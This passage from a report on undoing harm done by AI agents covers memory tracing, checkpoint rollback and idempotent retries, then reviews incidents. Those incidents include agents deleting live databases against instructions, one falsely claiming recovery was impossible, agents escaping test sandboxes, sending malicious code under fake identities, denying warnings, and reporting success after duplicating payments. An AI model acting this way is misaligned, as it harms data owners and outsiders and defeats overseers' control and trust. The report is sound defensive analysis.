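Retro partly remedies this by emailing the user a comparison of the old and new output if a repair changes what a program would have shown them. The company could likewise send the manager the corrected forecast with the differences marked, but the manager would still have to remember what the old forecast had led to.

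Even when an action is logged, its cause may be unclear. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a system that traces a harmful action back to the hidden instruction behind it. The system uses the reasoning that many agents write before each tool call, and it works less well when it has only the tool calls. The written reasoning may also leave out something that influenced the model.

The system can trace an attack across sessions. If the trace leads to a stored file or memory, the system searches older logs for the tool call that created or changed it, then continues from there. In an exploratory test on 45 cross-session attacks, it found the original instruction more than 85% of the time. This helps identify the bad transaction, but up to six of the 45 repairs would have started in the wrong place.

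### Tracing through an agent's memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and an error in these notes can outlast the task that caused it. Agent B might save the supplier's fraudulent account number, then write a monthly summary that includes it. Deleting the original note would leave the summary in place, and Agent B could use the number again next month.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, adapted damage tracing to AI agents that act on faulty memories. Their harness records which memories, tool results and earlier conclusions the agent cites at each step. Given a list of faulty memories, the system follows these citations forward to find everything that may depend on those memories. A step doesn't count as affected just because it came later.

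The system then checks whether each affected step has independent support. If Agent B took the account number from the faulty note but also cited a signed contract, the payment plan can stay. This check removes many false dependencies, but it can also keep a step that is only partly supported. For example, a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget stays if one sound source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

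Finally, the system deletes the faulty memories and quarantines the notes derived from them, which auditors can still read but the agent can't. It reruns only the affected steps needed to correct the answer to the user's last request.

The researchers tested this on 150 cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, in which the memories were poisoned, out of date, about the wrong user or badly summarised. They compared it with several other methods, the best of which used a language model to judge what to repair.

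| Result | Dependency tracing | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the failed answer | 85.3% | 77.3% |
| Same failure returned later | 26.6% | 12.1% |

Tracing also kept all the sound memories and made 41.8% fewer calls to a language model. But the failure came back in more than a quarter of cases, so fixing the answer often left something harmful in the memory. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rerunning less of the work.

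The system's quarantine rule may also contribute, because it covers a derived note only if the note contains a specific detail from the faulty memory, such as a number or a date. A note like "this supplier has moved to a new bank" would stay active.

In a harder test of 50 cases with several faults each, tracing corrected 68.0% of the answers, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, and the failure returned in only 5.9% of cases. These results assume that somebody has identified the faulty memories and that the harness has recorded the citations. The system misses damage when citations are missing and discards good work when they are spurious. The method repairs only the agent's own records, so any payments already sent would still need compensation.

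### How much research covers repair

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers on agents that learn from experience and found little evidence on repairing what had been derived from a bad memory. They point out that recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because an attacker has to show only one route that works, while a repair has to close every route by which the bad information could return. For that reason, the 26.6% in Wang and colleagues' test is at least as important as the 85.3%.

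*Always-On Agents*, the survey of agents with lasting memory, covers 435 works. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on stored information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it.

The researchers started with 97 works and added the rest in fifteen rounds of searching. They labelled each work by type, subject, the properties of stored information it dealt with, and which of ten stages it covered, from observing and writing to auditing and rollback. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels. Agreement on the stages was 0.82, where 1 is complete agreement.

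The 27 works are about 6% of the 435, but this is a rough guide to the field. The researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, deletion and similar topics, which probably raised the share. They also included surveys, benchmarks and older papers on human memory, which probably lowered it because such works would not be expected to offer a rollback mechanism.

Evidence is also thin for safeguards in general. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and catalogued 452 safeguards, ranging from preventing an attack to repairing damaged memory afterwards. The sources match a safeguard to a particular attack 660 times, but report direct tests of only 278 of these matches.

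*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do and why, lists recovery as an open problem. It also asks whether an operator can remove a poisoned memory without damaging the audit trail. Quarantine is a reasonable answer for most errors, since it keeps the record but hides it from the agent. It isn't enough when a customer has a legal right to have the data erased.

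## Does restoring a checkpoint put the agent back in a consistent state?

Repairing an agent's memory piece by piece requires knowing which pieces are bad. An operator who doesn't know can restore a checkpoint from before the error, which removes everything the agent has learned since. But a checkpoint holds only some of the state the agent depends on, and restoring it leaves the rest unchanged.

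Four kinds of state have to agree after a rollback:

- the agent's conversation and memory
- the files and records it works on
- its permissions and credentials
- the outside world, including payments and messages already sent

Suppose the company discovers the supplier fraud after Agent A has paid the invoice, and has a checkpoint from just before Agent A read the criminal's email.

| If the company restores only | What can go wrong |
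|---|---|
| Agent A's conversation and memory | Agent A doesn't know that it has paid, so it pays the criminal again |
| The files and records | Agent A still has the criminal's account number in its notes and enters it again |
| The permissions | A manager's one-time approval becomes valid again and covers a second payment |
| The outside world, because the bank returns the money | Agent A believes it has paid the supplier, so the real supplier goes unpaid |

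Restoring the first three together is no better, because Agent A would read the same email again and probably repeat the payment.

### The consistency condition

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, call the missing property "execution continuity". Everything the agent keeps through a rollback must be consistent with a single history that could have happened without the rollback.

Inside the system, this means that effects cannot outlive their causes. Let H be the set of events reflected in the restored state, and let a ≺ b mean that event a led to event b. Then:

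if b is in H and a ≺ b, then a is in H

For example, if Agent A's notes include a conclusion drawn from a spreadsheet, the restored files must include the version of the spreadsheet that the agent read.

A rollback doesn't restore the outside world, so the outside world needs a separate rule. The restored agent's assumptions about the world must be true now. It isn't enough that they were true when the system saved the checkpoint. The system therefore has to recheck them before the agent acts on them, as it does before releasing a held action.

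Vague wording in a checkpoint makes it harder to restore a consistent state. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 references that depended on outside context in the saved states they examined, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". An instruction to pay "tomorrow" means a different day if the system restores it two days later. The researchers recommend saving exact times, versions and identities instead.

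For the supplier fraud, a consistent state would include the old bank details, a used approval, and a record that the money went to a criminal. No checkpoint contains all three, so somebody has to assemble that state.

### What existing systems restore

Wu, Li and colleagues ran five systems on 347 tasks each, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per task, and looked for mismatches that could change the task's outcome.

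| System | What it saves | Runs where the checkpoint left out relevant state | Runs where restored parts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation and progress | 86% | 0% |
| CrewAI | Conversation and progress | 95% | 0% |
| Hermes | Mainly project files | 73% | 69% |
| Cline | Project files and task history | 82% | 72% |
| E2B | A whole virtual machine, including running programs | 0% | 0% |

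Saving more kinds of state helps only if the system restores them to the same moment. Cline, for instance, lets users restore the files, the task history or both. E2B avoids the problem by saving everything in the machine at once, but facts outside the machine had still changed in 16% of its runs.

These figures are counts of hazards, not harm. However, the researchers also showed that an attacker can exploit a mismatch between the restored files and agent state that the rollback did not restore.

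*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a security design for agents that saves before-images of files. Its Chronicle component copies a file's contents and metadata before the agent overwrites or deletes it, and links each copy to the action that prompted it. The agent can't alter the copies, and a user can restore the file with a rollback command.

By default, Chronicle keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days. An agent that changes 200 files a day would reach that limit in half a day. Chronicle can't reverse emails or calls to outside services, and Fokou recommends human approval for those. Parallax blocked 98.9% of 280 test attacks, but Fokou reports no success rate for rollbacks.

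Other systems focus on the agent's context and version it as programmers version code. *Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores the context as files that the agent can commit, branch and merge.

AgentGit saves the conversation, the record of tool calls, the environment settings and the intermediate reasoning, and it can start several branches from one checkpoint. In *AgentGit*, Li, Ping and colleagues (2025) tested it on a four-step task of finding research papers and then writing an introduction, an analysis and a discussion. Two candidate prompts for each of the three writing steps give eight combinations. Running each combination from the beginning takes 8 × 4 = 32 steps, while branching from checkpoints takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.

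AgentGit finished faster than the three frameworks it was compared with. It used far fewer tokens than two of them and about as many as the third, LangGraph, on which it is built. This is good evidence that checkpoints save repeated work, but the task changed nothing outside the agent, so it couldn't test recovery from a harmful action. The project's page, *Agent Git* (2025), also lists a feature for reversing database writes and calls to outside services. These reversals are compensations and have the same limits as any other compensation.

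The best evidence for restoring context and files together comes from *AgentRewind* (2026). Zhuang, Chen and colleagues gave 82 engineering tasks to GPT-5.4 and let it return to an earlier checkpoint when it got stuck.

| What happened when the agent got stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carried on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| It rewound its context but not the files | 43.9% |
| It rewound the files but not its context | 65.9% |
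| It rewound both | 87.8% |

In all the rewinding versions, the agent kept a short note about the failed attempt. Rewinding only the context was worse than not rewinding, because the context returned to an earlier point while the files still contained changes from the failed attempt.

### Why replay differs from database redo

After a crash, a database may have to redo committed writes, meaning repeat those that had not reached the disk. If the log records that transaction T1 wrote 2 into x, the database writes 2 into x again. It copies the value from the log without rerunning T1, so repeating the write does no harm.

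When a restored agent runs again, the harness sends the saved context to the model, which generates its next tool call anew. Zheng and colleagues, who described the duplicated $500 transfer to Bob, point out that tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output even when its settings remove deliberate randomness.

The test of that transfer used a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by reference number. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better, because a new payment should get a new reference number, and the restored agent has no reason to think it has already made this one.

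Restoring a checkpoint can leave the agent in an inconsistent state whether it saves its progress before or after acting. If it makes a payment and then records it, a crash between the two steps can cause a second payment. If it records the payment first, a crash can mean the payment is never made. Wu, Li and colleagues forced a failure between the two steps in 96 workflows. Recovery went wrong in 90 of them with the first order and 93 with the second.

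The agent could ask the bank whether the payment went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose a payment request times out, and compare two possibilities:

1. The request was lost. To finish the task, the agent must eventually send it again.
2. The request is delayed and will arrive after the agent has finished checking.

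Until the delayed request arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that resends in the first case will therefore resend in the second, and the bank will pay twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

Li measured this in simulated services. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. Across all the models, the agent reported success in 90% of the runs where it had duplicated something.

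### Returning the recorded result

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time the agent resends a request. The service carries out at most one request per key and answers repeats with the original result. When Li added support for keys to every write, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed the key when it retried.

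A rollback invites the second mistake, because the agent forgets which key it used. The harness should therefore manage the keys and store them in a log that no rollback can restore to an earlier version:

1. Before an outside call, the harness logs the request with a key.
2. It sends the request with that key and logs the result.
3. After a rollback, it compares each new outside call with the log.
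4. If the log contains the same action and its result, the harness returns that result without making the call. If the result is missing, it resends the original request with the original key.
5. If the action has changed, for example because it names a different recipient, the harness stops and asks for a new decision.

Logging the request first is now safe, because resending it with the same key can't cause a second payment as long as the bank still has the key on record.

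The difficult part is deciding what counts as the same action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its full content and a time period, so the key changes if a restored agent rewords the payment's description. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead computes it from chosen fields, which for a payment could be the supplier and the invoice number. By default it keeps keys for 24 hours, which is too short if the company discovers an error a week later.

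Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model to make the comparison, ignoring differences in reference numbers and timestamps but detecting a changed amount or recipient. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge the model could misjudge a call or be fooled. For payments, a fixed rule based on the invoice number seems safer.

The service that accepts a one-time approval should record its use, so that restoring the agent can't make the approval valid again. When Zheng and colleagues added such a record to their simulated approval service, it rejected every attempt to reuse an approval.

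The harness also needs clear rules about which steps to repeat. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out such rules in a formal specification and checks them by program against faults seen in real frameworks. In one of these faults, a workflow restarts from its first task even though the restored state already includes later work. The check covers only the specification, so developers must still test whether their own framework follows it.

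### Should the agent remember the failed attempt?

An agent that forgets everything when it rewinds may repeat its mistake. When Zhuang and colleagues removed the note about the failed attempt, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, below the 62.2% for an agent that never rewound. In one task, the agent ran a program with a setting that overwrote test files it was supposed to preserve. It rewound with a warning about the setting in its note, then used the right setting and finished the task.

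But the note comes from cancelled work, so reading it resembles a dirty read. If Agent A wrote its own note after the supplier fraud, it might include "use the new bank details from the supplier's email", and the error would survive the rollback. Zhuang and colleagues' tasks didn't involve this danger, because their agents were making engineering mistakes and a separate program identified which requirement they had failed.

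Cancelled work can also survive a rollback by accident. To save time, some systems keep the model's internal calculations from earlier text in a key-value cache. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, found that a discarded branch could still influence the model through this cache after the application had deleted the branch from its transcript. When misleading text was planted in the branch, it changed a later decision in 25 of 63 tests on seven models. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining transcript prevented this in all 63. The problem affects systems that keep a session's cache after a rollback, but not those that reuse cached calculations only for text that appears in the new request.

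*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that a full rollback also remove or mark the cancelled turns in the session history, undo unfinished writes to memory, and clean up the server that runs the model.

The agent can still safely keep some facts about the outside world, such as the fact that a payment left the company's account, because cancelling the task doesn't make them false. The supplier's supposed new account number, however, is a claim that Agent A accepted during the cancelled work. The harness can supply facts like the payment from its log, and whoever discovered the error can explain what went wrong.

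After the supplier fraud, that person could add a short note to Agent A's restored context saying that the email about new bank details was fraudulent, that the invoice payment went to a criminal, and that the bank is trying to recover the money. The criminal's account number can go on a list of blocked accounts that the payment system checks, so Agent A never has to read it.

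## Would this discipline have limited the damage in recent incidents?

The supplier fraud is invented, but agents have done real damage. Between July 2025 and July 2026, agents deleted three live databases, and agents in two hacking tests acted against people and companies outside the tests. The database owners recovered most or all of their data. After the hacking tests, the operators could remove what the agents had left behind, but they couldn't take back what the agents had sent or copied.

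These five cases are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often agents cause damage or how often recovery succeeds. People post about dramatic failures but rarely about a mistake they undid in a minute, and undetected errors go unreported. Any statement about what would have helped is also a judgement, because nobody has rerun the incidents with a different safeguard.

### Replit: a rollback that the agent called impossible

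In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin had been building an app for nine days with an agent from Replit, an online programming service, when the agent deleted his database of business executives, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing.

The agent then told Lemkin that the loss was permanent. According to his account, quoted by LatestLY, the agent said that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every saved version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, so both claims were wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a statement quoted by The Stack that the company had backups and that one click could restore a whole project.

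Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the backups. Either way, an agent's claim is poor evidence of what its operator can restore. In Advani's tests, agents claimed success after they had failed, and this agent made the opposite mistake. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have left the backup unused until it expired.

It is unclear how long the deletion went unnoticed, but the backup still existed when Lemkin looked for it. Because of the code freeze, restoring it probably discarded little work done since the backup was made.

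Isolation would probably have helped most. The agent was doing development work, yet it could write to the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating the development and live databases, so a similar mistake should destroy only test data. The code freeze was a much weaker barrier because it was only an instruction to the model. If Lemkin had removed the agent's write access, the database would have rejected the deletion.

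### PocketOS: backups within the agent's reach

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, a coding agent was working in the company's test environment on 24 April 2026 when a password or key didn't match. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live database.

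PocketOS's backups were on the same volume, so they disappeared too. Railway, which hosted the data, stated in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Such backups are useful after a bad edit, but they don't protect against an agent that can delete the volume. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions another agent that deleted a hosted database along with its snapshots.

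Crane contacted Railway's executives within ten minutes, but recovery still took about two days. PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them. The database had returned to its January state while the rest of the business was in April, which is the same kind of mismatch that a restored checkpoint can cause.

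Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery, and that it took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, which the agent could not reach.

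It therefore seems to have taken most of the two days to find someone who knew about those backups and could use them. The restoration probably left some work as well. If the rental companies had entered bookings into the old copy on Saturday, somebody had to merge those entries with the recovered data.

News reports disagree about who supplied the agent. Leib's article calls it Railway's product, but it came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway supplied only the hosting.

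Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace or project, and that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. The two accounts could both be true, because Abdelwahab doesn't say that the narrower tokens limit what their holder can do within a workspace or project. A token for a single project might still have been able to delete that project's database.

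Holding back the deletion would have helped most. Railway already waited 48 hours before deleting anything a customer asked to delete on its website, but it carried out deletion requests from other software immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee had explained this difference to another customer, who lost a volume that same month. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software and began delaying the deletion of backups.

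If Railway had made that change a week earlier and Crane had noticed the deletion just as quickly, he would have had more than 47 hours left to cancel it. A delay can hide a mistake if nothing visible happens until the end, but when a volume was deleted through Railway's website, Railway also emailed the customer a link for restoring it. Such a notice lets the owner discover the error while the data still exists.

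Putting the agent's task in a transaction would have helped only if the transaction system had also covered direct calls to Railway made with the token the agent found.

### Claude Opus 5: data lost while planning a change

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) traces the story to the developer's Reddit post. The developer had let the agent access the live database and repair its structure without supervision.

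The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing such changes. To plan a change, the version it used replayed the earlier changes in a second, disposable database. Madden, who works for Prisma, explains that the tool wiped this database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, since it was supposed to hold nothing of value. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables.

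The agent discovered the problem on its own within minutes, stopped, checked the damage and confessed to the developer. Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, takes its title from that message: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The agent behaved much better than Replit's, and this saved the developer time. But it did not stop before doing harm, as a fail-fast program does.

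Backups restored only part of the site. The lost data included nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the users' accounts and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because Prisma had begun rebuilding the database from an outdated description that didn't include them. The developer recovered some material from other sources and had to rebuild and refill the rest. Unlike tool descriptions, which an owner can research again, lost reviews can be rewritten only by the users who wrote them.

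Reviewing the agent's plan would probably not have prevented this, because the agent was still making the plan when the data disappeared. A system that held back destructive commands might also have let this one through. Its name, "migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison, but whether it was harmless depended on the address the agent supplied. The same sort of misclassification let emails through in the Atomix trials.

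Isolation would have been more reliable, because an agent with only a test database's address could not have made this mistake. A recent backup outside the agent's reach would have reduced the loss.

Madden argues that such incidents are failures of tools rather than agents, and reports that Prisma 8 plans changes without connecting to any database, which removes this particular hazard. However, Madden has a product to promote, and concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the live database's credentials from connecting to it directly.

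### The AISI test: messages that people had already read

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models could do if misused. In July 2026, during a hacking test with internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

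The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The most serious episode lasted about 34 hours, according to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical paper. While the agent was still working, an outsider publicly warned that the code was malicious, and the agent replied with denials.

AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other people affected. It found no resulting real-world harm, partly because the maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious did run the code, but in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

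Once the recipients had read the messages, nobody could undo that. Telling them what had happened was compensation. It corrected a false belief but didn't give back the time they had spent. It also would have come too late for anyone who had already run the code on an ordinary computer.

The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub that explained how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI ran the agents in isolated virtual machines, but GitHub still connected them. Deleting the first agent's machine would have left its instructions online for the others. Anyone using the later test results would also have to work out which ones depended on those instructions.

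Holding back outgoing messages and code would probably have stopped most of this, if someone competent had checked them before release. AISI had enabled internet access so agents could download tools. It could have allowed approved downloads and held everything else, although hacking tests with so little access might measure less of what a model can do. AISI now plans finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

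### OpenAI and Hugging Face: what a rebuild could not recover

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected it within days and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, at least a week after the break-in began, OpenAI linked it to its own test.

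OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led staff to discover agents misusing an internal service in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that service. They took the affected system offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw. Detection delay therefore includes the time it takes someone to understand an alert after it arrives.

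Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the flaws, replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered harmless test code that closely resembled real malware, and responders rebuilt any machine where they couldn't tell the two apart. A damage-tracing program likewise has to undo an action when it can't tell whether the action's apparent dependency on the damage is real.

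Good records helped Hugging Face trace the attack faster. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and used AI to analyze it in hours, which would usually have taken days. The first models it tried refused to help because the log was full of attack commands, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. A company that expects to rely on AI for tracing should test in advance whether its model will analyze such a log.

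On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file stores they had used to exchange messages. The day before, agents running a different model had found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. In Wang and colleagues' tests, faulty memories sometimes came back in a similar way.

Rebuilding could not make copied information private again. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, and one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face could delete the public copy, but not any copies other people had made.

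Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents gained permission to change some code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it released. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive cloud command the agent sent used a setting that only simulates the result. The incident therefore mainly tested recovery from disclosure and unauthorised access.

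OpenAI had isolated its agents and they broke out, so we can't simply conclude that isolation would have helped. Database theory assumes that a transaction can't attack the program that manages its locks, but a capable agent may do so. OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers, so that one flaw is not enough to let an agent out. Stopping the tests after the discovery on 5 July would probably have prevented the break-in.

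### Comparing the five cases

The last column of the table gives a judgement about which mechanism would have reduced the damage most.

| Incident | Action | Detection delay | What people restored, and how | What they could not restore | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database | Unclear | The data, from Replit's backup | No lasting data loss reported | Isolation: a separate development database |
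| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database and its backups | Under 10 minutes | Apparently all the data, from the host's separate backups | Two days of disrupted business | Holding back: a 48-hour delay |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Emptied a live database | Minutes | Most of the content, from backups, other sources and rebuilding | Some original data | Isolation, with a recent outside backup |
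| AISI test, July 2026 | Sent malicious code and messages to outsiders | Up to 3 days | Removed accounts and files with GitHub's help | What people had read, and their time | Holding back: a check on outgoing actions |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Broke into another company's systems | Days for Hugging Face, at least a week for OpenAI | Systems rebuilt from clean copies, with new credentials | The privacy of copied code and data | Stronger isolation, and an earlier stop |

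The PocketOS judgement is the firmest because we know that Crane needed ten minutes and that the delay would have lasted 48 hours. The two judgements about separate databases are nearly as firm, provided that the agent could not have found the live database's credentials elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did. The AISI judgement is weaker because it depends on a reviewer recognising malicious code that its author had tried to disguise, although the project's maintainer and a member of the public both recognised it.

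Compensation and tracing do not appear in the last column, although people used both. They made the clean-up more complete, but could start only after the data was gone or the messages had arrived. Ordinary locking between transactions would have made little difference in any of the five cases. The agents did their damage by reaching systems they should not have been able to change, and a lock doesn't stop an authorised program from deleting a database once it holds the lock.
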